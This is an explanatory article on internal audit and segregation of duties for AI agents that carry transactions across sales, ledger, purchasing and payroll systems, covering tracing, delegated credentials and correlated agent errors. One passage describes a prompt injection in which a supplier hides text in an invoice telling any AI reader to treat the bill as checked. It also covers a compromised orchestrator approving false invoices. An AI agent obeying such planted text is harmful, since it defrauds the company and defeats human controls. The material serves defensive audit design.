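# Internal audit and segregation of duties for AI agents that act across several business systems

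## Segregation of duties and agents that cross business systems

Segregation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it alone. In a purchasing department, for example, the employee who orders goods does not also approve the payment for them. Businesses divided tasks this way long before computers, and accounting and payroll software now supports it through permissions.

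AI agents complicate segregation of duties. An agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps in business systems. Companies now let agents carry one transaction from a sales platform to the ledger, and on to purchasing and payroll. Each system checks what its own agent may do, but no system holds a record of the whole transaction. Duties the company meant to keep apart can therefore end up under one control without any system reporting a conflict.

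### Internal control and internal audit

Segregation of duties is a form of internal control. Many companies follow the internal control framework of COSO, a committee of American accounting and auditing bodies. COSO defines internal control as a process that a board, managers and other staff carry out to get reasonable assurance that the company will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. The assurance is only "reasonable" because the checking needed to rule out every error would cost a company more than the errors themselves.

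Some controls prevent mistakes, such as a spending limit that blocks orders that are too large. Others detect mistakes afterward, such as a monthly comparison of the bank statement with the ledger, which can reveal a payment that should not be there. COSO expects management to separate incompatible duties and, where that is impractical, to choose an alternative control. For example, an office with two employees cannot divide a purchase among four people, so the owner reads the bank statements instead.

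Internal audit also has to check whether the controls work, preferably using people who do not run them. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, describes this arrangement in its Three Lines Model, and published a revised version on July 8, 2026 among its *Statements of Position*. Management, the first line, owns the risks and designs and operates the processes and controls. The second line, which usually includes compliance officers, provides specialist expertise, monitoring and challenge. Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance on how well all of this works and takes on no management responsibility.

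Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, objects that the new wording makes the second line so broad that it is hard to tell who is outside it. One of his examples is an information security team, which designs and runs controls and also advises others on theirs. This matters for agents because a business system's security team may both set an agent's permissions and review them.

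The third line is easier to define. In the previous version of the model, the IIA set out what its independence from management requires. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and can meet that executive without managers present. Auditors have free access to the people and data they need. They make no management decisions and do not give assurance on any activity they are, or recently were, responsible for. Under that rule, an auditor who helped configure a purchasing agent could not give independent assurance on its controls the following quarter.

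Auditors can still work closely with other functions. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) urges audit, risk and compliance staff to share information, since enterprise-wide risks are harder to detect when each function keeps what it knows to itself.

### The four duties

Auditors usually want different people to authorize a transaction, record it, have custody of the asset, and reconcile the records. McGill University's *Internal Controls* divides the first three duties among different people and lists reconciliation, the periodic comparison of source documents with the accounting records, as a separate check. Someone who holds the cash and also keeps the books can take money and write an entry that hides the theft. If the same person does the reconciling, nobody else will come across the entry.

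A standard worked example comes from computer security. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson described how a company buys and pays for goods. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, retell it in four steps:

1. Someone orders the goods and records the details of the order.
2. Someone records the arrival of the invoice and checks it against the order.
3. Someone verifies that the goods have arrived and that they match the invoice.
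4. Someone authorizes payment to the supplier against the invoice.

The company does not want to pay for an order that nobody placed, or for goods that differ from the order or the invoice. Giving each step to a different person would prevent this, but Li and colleagues note that it may be stricter than necessary. They suggest letting the person who places the order also record the invoice, provided that the whole task takes at least three people and that whoever places the order does not authorize payment. Computer scientists likewise state the general rule as a minimum number of users who must cooperate to complete a task. A company therefore has to judge which pairs of steps are dangerous to give to one person.

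Clark and Wilson gave a reason for separating duties that goes beyond preventing fraud. A computer can keep its records consistent with one another, but it normally has no sensors to check them against the physical world. A company does this indirectly by giving parts of an operation to different people, such as a loading dock worker who sees the boxes. An agent that matches an invoice to an order has only compared two records. If a second agent confirms delivery from a third record, the company gains another consistency check, but nobody has checked that the boxes are on the dock.

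The same principle applies to the people who build and maintain the systems. In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets the rules for federal agencies, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asks managers to consider separating the design, testing and implementation of new systems so that no one person controls every critical stage of a process. Otherwise, a person who could not get a false payment past an automated check might rewrite it.

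### Agents, orchestrators and the accounts they use

*Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, distinguishes a single agent from a workflow of several. The single agent performs a three-way match, which compares an order, an invoice and a record of receipt. This match covers roughly the middle two of Clark and Wilson's steps. In the workflow, an orchestrator assigns the matching to one agent, research into discrepancies to another and correspondence with the vendor to a third. It then sends the resolved issue for final approval.

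An orchestrator is software, sometimes itself an agent, that assigns tasks to agents and passes data between them. A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another agent's instruction or input. A transaction chain is all the steps, across all systems, that follow from one business event, such as a closed deal.

An agent needs an account in each system where it acts. Often this is a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. When several agents share one, the log shows the same name for all of them, and KPMG warns that this weakens the audit trail. Separate accounts fix this, but a log entry still records only the account. Auditors also need to know the controlling party, meaning the person or software that decides what the account does, because one orchestrator may control two accounts with different names.

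Companies check permissions through regular access reviews. The people responsible for a system go through the identities that can log in to it and confirm or remove each one's permissions. They also look for forbidden pairs, such as the right to create a vendor together with the right to pay one. These reviews are a sensible way to catch an employee who changed jobs and kept the old permissions. However, they cover one system at a time, and they check what an identity can do there. They don't show what happened in a given transaction or who directed it.

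KPMG says an orchestrated workflow can combine traditionally separate roles in a single process. The firm suggests that companies look for such conflicts before they deploy the workflow. It offers no measurements of how often the conflicts occur.

### The PwC case

In July 2026, Acciarri and Sullivan of PwC's US technology risk practice described such a case in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*. Their example is a global technology company with agents on four platforms. In Salesforce, the sales platform, an agent qualifies leads, creates opportunities (records of possible deals) and generates quotes. When a deal closes, an agent in Oracle takes over and posts the revenue. An agent in SAP buys the outside services the company needs to deliver what it has sold. In Workday, the personnel and pay system, an agent onboards new sales staff, updates commission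 plans and recommends pay adjustments, based partly on sales performance.

Each platform's security team reviewed and approved the permissions of its own agent. No agent had conflicting access, and every access review passed. For nine months, no alert fired and no exception report showed a problem.

The Oracle agent was posting revenue for contracts that depended on third-party services before the full cost of those services was visible. Meanwhile, the SAP agent was buying the services, which added to the cost of each deal, and the Workday agent was updating commission tiers and speeding up bonus eligibility based on the same deals. No human reviewed the economics of a deal from end to end. In 87 cases, the commission exceeded the margin left after third-party costs. Internal audit discovered the pattern through a manual margin analysis that happened to cover the right data at the right time.

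Acciarri and Sullivan say the conflict arises in the orchestration between the four platforms. They write that the controls "didn't fail" but "weren't built for this." In their view, ordinary company controls assume that humans act, systems enforce rules and auditors review logs. They propose making controls follow the transaction across platforms.

PwC doesn't name the company or say whether it is a single client, a composite or an illustration. It publishes no data and puts no dollar figure on the loss. The article also gives no total for the deals closed in those nine months, so 87 could be a large or very small share of them. PwC sells advice on this kind of problem. The case is a good explanation of how such a loss could happen, and every step is plausible, but it isn't evidence of how common such losses are.

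The diagnosis is also open to some doubt. Nobody stole anything, and four honest employees in four departments, each working from one screen, could have produced the same 87 cases. Of the four duties, the agents did plenty of authorizing and recording, but nobody reconciled what a deal brought in with what it cost for nine months. Human staff might have noticed anyway, if a sales manager knew that a job needed an expensive subcontractor or a payroll clerk queried an odd bonus. No company should count on that as a control, but the company in PwC's account removed this chance to catch the problem without adding a check on the whole transaction.

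### An invented deal

PwC publishes no figures for any single deal, so the figures in this example are invented. A company sells a project for $100,000 and must pay an outside firm $82,000 to deliver part of the work, which leaves a margin of $18,000. At the salesperson's original commission rate of 12% of the price, the commission would be $12,000 and the company would keep $6,000. But closing the deal moves the salesperson into a higher tier, at 20%, so the commission is $20,000 and the company loses $2,000.

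| System | What its agent does | Why the system permits the step |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Closes the deal at $100,000 | The price is within the agent's quoting limits |
| Oracle | Posts $100,000 of revenue | A signed contract supports the entry |
| SAP | Buys outside services for $82,000 | The order is within the agent's purchasing limit |
| Workday | Raises the commission rate from 12% to 20% and sets the payment at $20,000 | The approved commission plan includes the higher tier |

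A reviewer who checked any one of these systems would find a permitted step and a correct figure. The deal breaks only a chain rule, which is a condition on the whole transaction. The rule here is that commission must not exceed margin, and testing it requires the price, the third-party cost and the commission together. In this example, Workday has the price and the commission, SAP has the cost, and nobody has configured either system to compare them.

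The loss occurs only because the commission plan ignores cost and the chain of steps finishes before anyone compares the cost with the commission. Changing the plan alone would prevent the loss. If the company paid commission on margin, 20% would come to $3,600 and the deal would make money.

### How common agents and AI audits are

Recent surveys cover auditors' own use of AI better than they cover audits of agents. Gartner (2026) polled chief audit executives at a webinar and found that 93% reported some use of AI, while 60% of audit functions had no formal strategy for it. *Audit functions use AI, but many lack a formal strategy* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the poll took place in May and reached 161 executives. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their plans, though these could range from reading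 a policy to testing an agent. *Putting new COSO GenAI internal controls guidance into practice*, a Deloitte article by Steele, Kovesdy and Hittner, cites a figure of 21% for organizations with a mature governance model for autonomous agents. In 2026, Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, asked nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals about coordinating assurance across functions, and the IIA reports that only 9% described a mature effort. None of these figures shows how many companies have agents that carry a transaction across several systems.

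## Reconstructing one transaction from the records of several systems

To test a rule such as "commission must not exceed margin", an auditor first has to reconstruct the transaction. Acciarri and Sullivan suggest that companies ask whether they could do this for a transaction an auditor picked at random, with evidence of every step from the first action to the final posting.

To reconstruct a transaction, the auditor lists the agents and the handoffs between them, chooses a transaction, collects each system's records of it, joins those records, and tests whether anything is missing. For the hypothetical $100,000 deal, the auditor finds entries in four systems and shows that they belong to the same transaction.

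### Listing the agents and the handoffs

The IT department's list of agents is probably too short. Acciarri and Sullivan warn about agents that business users build with low-code tools, which let people assemble software from ready-made parts. A sales manager might build one that copies closed deals into a spreadsheet for the pay team, and IT might never hear of it. *AI Agents Are Creating an Enterprise Visibility Gap* (2026), the consulting firm BRG's short notice of an interview, also mentions agent features that are switched on by default and shared API keys. These keys are secret strings that programs present in place of a password, and sharing them causes the same confusion in a log as sharing accounts.

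To follow a transaction across systems, an auditor needs to know which accounts each agent uses, which systems it can reach, what event starts it and which orchestrator assigns its work. The auditor also needs to know whether the agent uses a delegated credential, which lets it act on someone else's behalf. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) proposes a control design for agents that handle money, in which every agent has a permanent identifier, a declared purpose, a status and a named human owner.

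Asking around finds only the agents that people remember. A second check is to export a list of every account that created or changed a record in the four systems last month, remove the accounts of named employees, and ask who owns the rest. This will miss an agent that works through an employee's own login, although forty entries in one minute under a payroll clerk's name would be a good clue.

The list of handoffs records which agent sends data, which agent receives it, what the data is and what route it takes. In the invented company, an orchestrator passes details of each closed deal from the Salesforce agent to the agents in Oracle, SAP and Workday, making three handoffs. An auditor can sometimes find a problem from this list before opening any logs. For example, if no handoff gives the Workday agent the third-party cost and that agent cannot look it up in SAP, it cannot compare commission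 with margin.

### Choosing a deal and collecting its records

A list of signed contracts is a better place to choose the deal from than the software that traces agents' activity. A deal with a broken trace may be missing from that software, so sampling from it would make the records look better than they are. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the company can reconstruct a deal, but an auditor looking for losses would do better to pick deals with large outside costs and a recent change of commission tier. Working backward from a few commission payments also helps, because a search that starts from closed deals will never find a commission that no deal supports.

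The four systems will not supply matching records. Acciarri and Sullivan note that agents from Salesforce, SAP, Oracle and Workday each expose different telemetry, meaning the data that software emits about its own activity. The auditor therefore collects from each system the business record, such as the purchase order, and the log entry that identifies the account responsible for it. The orchestrator's log is just as important, since it may be the only record of what each agent received. Auditors should export all of this themselves and convert the times to one time zone.

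Auditors also need to find out what each entry means. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes event logs as "partial, policy-shaped traces" that people, software settings and incentives all affect. According to the paper, the same label may mean routine progress in one organization and a compliance violation in another. For example, "approved" might mean in one system that a manager read the order, and in another that the amount was under a limit and nobody looked at it. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no measurements, but an auditor can check what the entries in a given system mean by asking its owner what produces each one.

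### The joined record

For the invented deal, the result might look like this:

| Time | System | Identity | Action | Identifier | Input received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Salesforce | svc-sales | Closes the deal at $100,000 | Trace T1, deal D-1047 | Customer's signed quote |
| 10:03 | Oracle | svc-ledger | Posts $100,000 of revenue | Trace T1, deal D-1047 | Deal number, customer, price, contract |
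| 10:41 | SAP | svc-buying | Orders outside services for $82,000 | Trace T2, order PO-5520 | Customer, description of services, delivery date |
| 10:44 | Workday | svc-pay | Raises the commission rate from 12% to 20% and sets the payment at $20,000 | Trace T1, deal D-1047, employee E-212 | Deal number, price, employee number |

The last column best explains the loss. The Workday agent received the price but not the cost, although the $82,000 order had been in SAP for three minutes. The Oracle agent could not have received the cost at 10:03, because the order did not exist yet. But these readings depend on the clocks being accurate. If SAP's clock ran five minutes slow, the order actually went in at 10:46, after Workday set the commission.

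The SAP row has a different trace label and no deal number, so the auditor had to infer that the order belongs to this deal. The auditor should mark that link as inferred in the joined record, because the comparison of commission with margin depends on it.

### How an identifier travels

The trace labels in the table stand for long numbers that software passes from one system to the next. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from one of the main bodies that set technical rules for the web, defines how this works for web requests. Each request has a header, a line of data that travels with it, and the standard puts a value such as this one there:

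`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two characters give the version of the format. The next 32 are the trace-id, which identifies the whole operation. The 16 after that are the parent-id, which identifies the request as the caller knows it, and the final two hold settings. In the invented deal, the header would travel as follows:

1. The Salesforce agent starts without an incoming header, so its tracing software creates a new trace-id and parent-id.
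2. The agent sends the header to the orchestrator along with the details of the deal.
3. The orchestrator keeps the trace-id, replaces the parent-id with one for its own operation, and sends the header on to the Oracle agent.
4. Oracle's tracing software records both numbers.

Anyone who later searches for the trace-id should find all the steps, and the parent-ids show which step called which.

The trace breaks if the header goes missing. Under the standard, a system that receives no header creates a new trace-id, which is why the SAP order has T2. No error appears, because SAP's tracing software followed the standard. The trace also breaks when a handoff goes through a spreadsheet, or when an overnight job picks up the day's deals and isn't programmed to reuse the original trace-id. Some services restart traces deliberately for privacy.

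W3C designed the standard for following and debugging transactions across software, which engineers can often do with a sample of requests. Recording every request takes too many resources under heavy load, so tracing software may keep only some of them. A setting in the header tells the next system that the caller may have recorded the request, but it does not guarantee that anyone stores the whole trace. An auditor who needs the trace of a particular transaction may therefore find that nobody kept it.

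The standard also forbids personal or otherwise sensitive information in these fields. A company therefore cannot put an employee's name in the header and needs to store the trace-id beside the deal number in at least one system. The trace-id alone cannot link all the records of a deal, because a supplier's invoice may arrive a month later in a new request with a new trace-id. The company can use the deal number to link those records and the trace to see which software called which.

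Agents often reach other systems through tools. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, can carry the same trace values in its `_meta` field, but these values do not describe the agent. Greptime (2026), a vendor of monitoring software, explains that traditional tracing had standard entries for web requests and database calls but none for invoking an agent.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* fills this gap. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for telemetry, and a span is its record of one operation. The conventions include names for invoking an agent and running a tool, and fields for the agent's identifier, version and conversation. An auditor can use these fields to see which version of an agent was using the svc-pay account at 10:44.

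The conventions make recording instructions and messages optional, and a company has to switch it on. Otherwise, the log may show that the orchestrator invoked the Workday agent but not the instructions it sent, and the last column of the joined record would be empty. The conventions are also unfinished, so auditors who compare logs from different months may find that the field names have changed. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, still with the status "Development", and had made no official release there by August 21.

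### Linking one event to a deal, an order and an employee

A traditional event log assigns each event to exactly one case, such as one order. The commission entry in Workday doesn't fit this format, because it concerns a deal, an employee and, through the deal, a purchase order. An object-centric event log lets one event refer to any number of objects. *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (Berti, Koren and colleagues, 2023) defines a standard format for such logs.

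The format has two kinds of link. The first joins an event to an object and includes a qualifier, a short label for the object's role in the event. For example, the commission event could link to deal D-1047 with the qualifier "earned on" and to employee E-212 with the qualifier "paid to". The second joins two objects, so order PO-5520 could link to deal D-1047 with the qualifier "bought for". To test the chain rule, the auditor's software starts at the commission, follows the link to the deal, and collects every order bought for it.

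Berti and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without these links. A company orders 500 cows, raises the order to 600, and receives two invoices, one for the first 500 and one for the other 100. An analyst who forces the data into one case per invoice has to copy the order into both cases, and will count 1,200 cows if they add up the orders without removing the duplicate.

The same example includes a fraud. An employee called Mario enters an invoice for a notebook computer at 9:00 and creates the order for it only at 17:00. The next morning Sam, a financial controller, blocks the payment. Mario removes the block that night, and the company pays the invoice at the end of the month. The log records "Robot" as the identity behind this payment and both of the proper payments for the cows. An auditor who reads only the payment entries would see a robot paying three invoices. The auditor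 can find the difference only by following the link from the payment to the invoice, and from there to the block that Mario removed.

The format also keeps the history of an object's values. An auditor can look up whether the quantity on the cow order was 500 or 600 on a given date. For the invented deal, the same feature would show the third-party cost on file when Oracle posted the revenue and when Workday set the commission.

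The format can store a link between PO-5520 and D-1047, but an auditor still has to find evidence that the two belong together.

### Matching records that share no identifier

When no common identifier exists, the auditor compares other details, usually the amount, the customer and the time. This works well between Salesforce and Oracle, where both records show $100,000 for the same customer one minute apart. The SAP order is harder to match because it records the cost, $82,000, which appears nowhere in the sales record. The auditor can match it only by the customer, the description of the services and the time.

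Matching can produce a false link, which joins records from different deals, or a missed link, which leaves related records apart. For example, if the auditor searches only for orders placed on the day of the sale, the search misses this deal's order, which the SAP agent placed two days later. The deal then seems to have no outside cost and a margin of $100,000, so the $20,000 commission passes the test.

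A false link can hide the loss too. Suppose the same customer signs a second $100,000 deal that afternoon. This one needs $60,000 of outside services, and its salesperson is still on the 12% rate. If the auditor attaches each order to the wrong deal, the figures change as follows:

| Deal | Commission | Margin with the correct order | Margin with the orders swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20,000 | $18,000 | $40,000 |
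| Second | $12,000 | $40,000 | $18,000 |

With the correct orders, the first deal breaks the rule, but if the orders are swapped, both deals pass. The total spent on outside services is $142,000 either way, so comparing totals would not reveal the mistake.

A wider search, say seven days instead of one, misses fewer links but makes more false ones. An auditor can estimate both errors by hiding the identifiers on deals that kept them, running the matching rule and counting the mistakes. The estimate may be too favorable, since the deals that lost their identifiers could also have messier records. A person should read the contract and the purchase order for deals that break the rule or come close to it.

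### Testing whether the record is complete

Small losses at each handoff add up. If each of the three handoffs keeps the identifier 98% of the time, and failures are independent, about 94% of chains are complete (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98). In 1,000 deals, about 59 would have a gap. With eight handoffs, about 85% of chains would be complete.

The three handoffs may not fail independently. If they all failed on the same deals, 98% of chains would be complete, compared with 94% if they always failed on different deals. Which deals are affected matters more. If large orders went through a form that drops the identifier, the broken chains would include the deals with the highest outside costs, where a commission is most likely to exceed the margin.

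An auditor who successfully reconstructs one deal learns little about the rest. If 94% of deals have an unbroken chain of records, a single deal will usually be in order, and even a random sample of 25 has about a 22% chance of containing no broken chain.

A better test is coverage, which *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) defines as the number of expected events with at least one validated record, divided by the number of expected events. The number of expected events must come from a source other than the log being tested. If the auditor counts only the events in the log, a missing event is left out of both numbers and coverage is always 100%.

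For example, a company's contract files might list 1,000 closed deals, of which 400 need outside services. If each deal should produce one record in Salesforce, one in Oracle and one in Workday, and each of the 400 should also produce an order in SAP, the auditor expects 3,400 records. If the auditor finds 3,332, coverage is 98%. But if all 68 missing records are SAP orders, 17% of the deals with outside services have no cost attached. Auditors should therefore calculate coverage for each system separately.

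Even good coverage does not reveal an action that nobody expected and no system recorded. Brömme accepts this limit and calls the ratio an indicator of completeness rather than proof.

Records can also disappear while software is writing them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured this in a log file on one machine. The log lost 9.66% of records when two writers added entries at the same time, 21.93% with four writers and 31.32% with eight. Some entries were also written as broken lines, which the software reading the log skipped without reporting. The full system's log covered every case when Jing ran the main benchmark one case at a time, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the problem.

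Jing's repair makes writers take turns and forces each entry to disk. No records were lost in five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

Auditors should not apply these rates to Oracle or SAP, whose databases are built to handle many users at once. The rates are more relevant to an orchestrator that a company built itself and that logs to a plain file, especially since that log may be the only record of what each agent received. An auditor can easily test for the problem by having several agents write numbered entries at the same time and then counting the entries in the file.

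### Evidence from before and after an action

A complete set of log entries may still not show that anyone had authority to act. Gong and colleagues divide the necessary evidence into what comes before an action and what comes after it. The earlier evidence shows why the company allowed the action, and includes the agent's identity, its mandate, the source of its data, the version of the policy in force, the limits and any approvals. The later evidence shows the result, such as the system's response, the payment reference, delivery of the service, the accounting entry and any unresolved exception.

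For the $82,000 order, the earlier evidence would include the SAP agent's purchasing limit as it stood at 10:41. A screenshot taken on the day of the audit is not enough, because somebody may have raised the limit since. The later evidence would include the order number and proof that the outside firm did the work. The company needs both the earlier and the later evidence to prove that the purchase was authorized and that it went through.

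Gong and colleagues ran 48 synthetic cases through three versions of a prototype and counted how many of 13 evidence fields each version filled. The version that gave the agent direct access to payments filled 38.5% of them. A version that checked policy before acting, but in the same layer that ran the agent, filled 53.8%. The version with a separate control component filled all 13 and kept enough information for someone to replay every decision. Its full score is unsurprising, since the researchers designed the fields around that version. In the four cases where a payment went through but the service never arrived, the two simpler versions still marked the job complete.

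One study examined 1,700 real transactions on a public blockchain, of which 1,193 matched its rule for a payment made under a signed authorization. The public record showed the payer, the recipient and the amount, but not whether an institution had approved the payment or whether the buyer received anything for it.

The 13 fields include the agent's identity, its mandate, the control decision and the outcome. The list has no field for the wider transaction chain, so a company would have to add one, such as a deal number. Each of the four actions in the invented deal could have a full set of evidence and still contribute to a $2,000 loss.

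Brömme's minimum record does include a reference to the previous record, along with the event's type and time, the actor, the policy version and signatures. His model, which he has not tested in a working system, is most useful for its account of what each technical safeguard can support:

| Safeguard | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash, a short code computed from a file's contents | The file still matches the version that produced the code | Whether the contents were true in the first place |
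| Digital signature | A particular key signed the record | Whether the signer had authority or was honest |
| Logger | The event passed through the logging software | Whether other events bypassed it |
| Recorded approval | Somebody recorded a decision to approve | Whether the approver understood the consequences |

Each row depends on further conditions. A signature, for instance, means little if several agents can use the same key.

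### What happened and the reason the model gave

An agent's log may also contain the model's explanation of what it did. The log can show when the model produced the explanation, but that does not make the explanation accurate. An auditor with four systems to get through will still be tempted to rely on it because it is easy to read. Brömme argues more generally that an agent's report of an action is useful but insufficient, because the agent under examination may also be the one reporting it.

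Gong and colleagues keep the model's rationale separate from the rule checks. They store the rationale to help diagnose problems, but it cannot authorize anything. A separate component applies fixed rules and records which ones passed, with a reason code. Anyone who reruns the check with the same inputs and the same version of the rules should get the same result, whereas a model prompted for its rationale again may give a different explanation.

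The record of the rules can show that the commission plan allowed a 20% rate, but if the Workday agent chose to recommend the change, the record doesn't show why. The auditor can still compare the agent's explanation with its inputs. Suppose the agent wrote that it had raised the rate after confirming that the deal was profitable. The joined record shows that it received a deal number, a price and an employee number. Unless another log shows that it looked up the cost in SAP, the auditor has no evidence that it checked the profit.

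## When two agents count as separate parties

The joined record of the $100,000 deal contains four account names: svc-sales, svc-ledger, svc-buying and svc-pay. Segregation of duties assumes that different names mean independent judgments. This is usually reasonable for employees, who have their own passwords and risk losing their own jobs. It is much less safe for agents, because a company can create a second agent account in minutes, and the agent behind it may have the same model, instructions and orchestrator as the first.

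Suppose a company has one agent that enters supplier invoices and another that approves them for payment. Each has its own account with permission for its own step only, so both pass their access reviews. But the orchestrator holds the credentials for both accounts and decides what each agent does. Anyone who takes over the orchestrator can enter a false invoice and approve it, and the log will record the two steps under different accounts.

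### Five grounds for separation

An auditor can compare the two agents on five grounds:

| Ground | What the auditor asks | What separation protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Does each agent log in with its own key? | A thief who steals one key and uses it for both steps |
| Controlling party | Can one person or program direct both agents? | Fraud by whoever directs them, or a break-in there |
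| Underlying model | Do both agents run on the same model, or on close relatives? | The same mistake in both steps |
| Instructions and memory | Do the agents share a prompt, a rulebook or stored notes? | A bad instruction or a false note that misleads both |
| Accountable person | Does a different employee answer for each agent? | An employee who can change both agents, and errors that nobody feels responsible for |

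Separate credentials stop a simple theft, but an outsider can also manipulate agents without stealing anything. In a prompt injection attack, for example, a supplier could hide text in an invoice that instructs any AI reading it to treat the bill as already checked. Both agents would log in correctly, but because they read the same invoice, the hidden text could mislead each of them. A different model might ignore the text, but it would be safer for the reviewer to take the quantity from the warehouse's record instead of the invoice.

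Shared memory causes a similar problem. If the preparer stores a note that the supplier confirmed a higher price, the reviewer may treat the note as fact. KPMG warns that agents may rationalize another agent's inaccurate output because checking it may be outside their task. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system, including editing its instructions, from the authority to approve its outputs.

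COSO wants every AI tool to have a named owner with the authority to change it. If one manager owns both the preparer agent and the reviewer agent, that manager can complete a payment alone, whereas two separate owners would have to collude. The threat of losing a job doesn't deter an agent, so deterrence has to depend on the people accountable for it.

Two agents can be separate in some respects and not in others. An auditor therefore has to decide which risk a control addresses before counting the parties, including when a company requires a minimum number of parties for a task.

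### What a delegated credential records

When an agent acts for a particular employee, the record should name both. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to a system, can do this. The software presents a token, a digital pass that can specify whom the software represents, where the token is valid and when it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program trades one token for another.

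Suppose Dana, a purchasing manager, asks the buying agent to place an order in SAP:

1. The agent sends two tokens to the authorization server, the software that issues tokens. One identifies Dana and the other identifies the agent.
2. The server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for Dana. Dana's token can include a `may_act` field that names who may do so.
3. The server issues a new token for SAP, with Dana as the subject and the agent as the actor.
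4. SAP checks the new token and accepts the order.

The relevant part of the new token might look like this:

```
"sub": "dana@example.com",
"act": { "sub": "svc-buying" }
```

Jones and colleagues call this delegation, as distinct from impersonation, where the token names only Dana and SAP treats the agent as Dana. Delegation is impossible if the agent leaves out its own token in step 1, so the auditor should check that the agent includes it. The auditor should also check that SAP copies the actor's name into its log, because the token may expire within minutes.

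A token can also hold a chain of actors. If Dana's request went through the orchestrator, the new token can list the orchestrator inside the agent's entry as an earlier actor. This could reveal the problem, since the same orchestrator would appear in both the preparer's and the reviewer's tokens. However, the standard requires the receiving system to ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow an action, so SAP would let the reviewer approve the invoice. The auditor could find the match afterward, but only if the company kept the chain and the orchestrator took part in the token exchange. An orchestrator that just sends written instructions to the agents would appear in neither token.

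The chain can also get lost between systems. McGuinness (2026, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*) points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across several kinds of token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*) add that OAuth has no common rules for preserving and validating the chain over successive exchanges. Both papers propose extensions to the standard, so a company with four platforms shouldn't assume its vendors already agree on how to handle the chain.

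Canceling Dana's original token doesn't automatically cancel the agent's new one. If Dana leaves the company at noon, the agent might keep placing orders in Dana's name until its own token expires.

### What a shared account erases

If the preparer and the reviewer both log in through a shared service account, such as svc-finance, the auditor can't tell whether two agents did the work or one agent did both steps, or which employee, if any, they were acting for.

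The shared account also needs every permission that any of its agents needs, so the preparer can approve invoices even if no one intended it to. If the preparer starts entering false invoices, the company can't cut off its access without also stopping the reviewer.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on agent identity. In the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for public comments on how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf and how to trace their actions back to a human authorization. Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST intends to produce a practice guide with example set-ups. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has published a summary of the comments and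 is still collecting more, according to the center's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI).

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on those comments, calls for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. It also warns that people commonly let agents use their personal logins, which makes it hard to prove later who did what. Auditors can reasonably ask for separate identities now, without waiting for the guide, although two agents with separate credentials can still make the same mistake.

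### A reviewer that shares the preparer's errors

KPMG argues that conflicts between duties get worse when agents share a model. The firm says that people on a team naturally check one another because they have different perspectives, whereas a single flaw in a shared model can affect all the agents at once. KPMG gives no measurements of this effect.

Suppose the preparer gets 5% of invoices wrong and the reviewer misses 10% of those errors. Then 0.5% of all invoices go through with an error (5% × 10%). If the reviewer instead misses 60% of the errors because it makes the same mistakes as the preparer, 3% of all invoices go through with an error (5% × 60%).

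To see what the company would notice, assume that each invoice needs a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the bill matches the order. Assume also that the reviewer, working alone, would get 10% of all invoices wrong. For 10,000 invoices, the results are:

| | Independent errors | Reviewer shares 60% of the preparer's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer's errors | 500 | 500 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 450 | 200 |
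| Errors that go through | 50 | 300 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer disputes | 950 | 700 |
| Invoices on which the agents agree | 8,600 | 9,100 |

The reviewer that shares the preparer's errors lets through six times as many errors as the other reviewer. It also agrees with the preparer more often, so a manager who judged the control by its agreement rate would prefer it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two models are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of items that both get wrong is:

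p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If the preparer errs 5% of the time and the reviewer 10%, both fail 0.5% of the time when their errors are uncorrelated, and 3% of the time when the correlation is about 0.38. The rate can reach at most 5%, when the reviewer misses everything the preparer gets wrong.

### How often different models make the same mistake

A correlation of 0.38 is realistic, at least on test questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer for each of the 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

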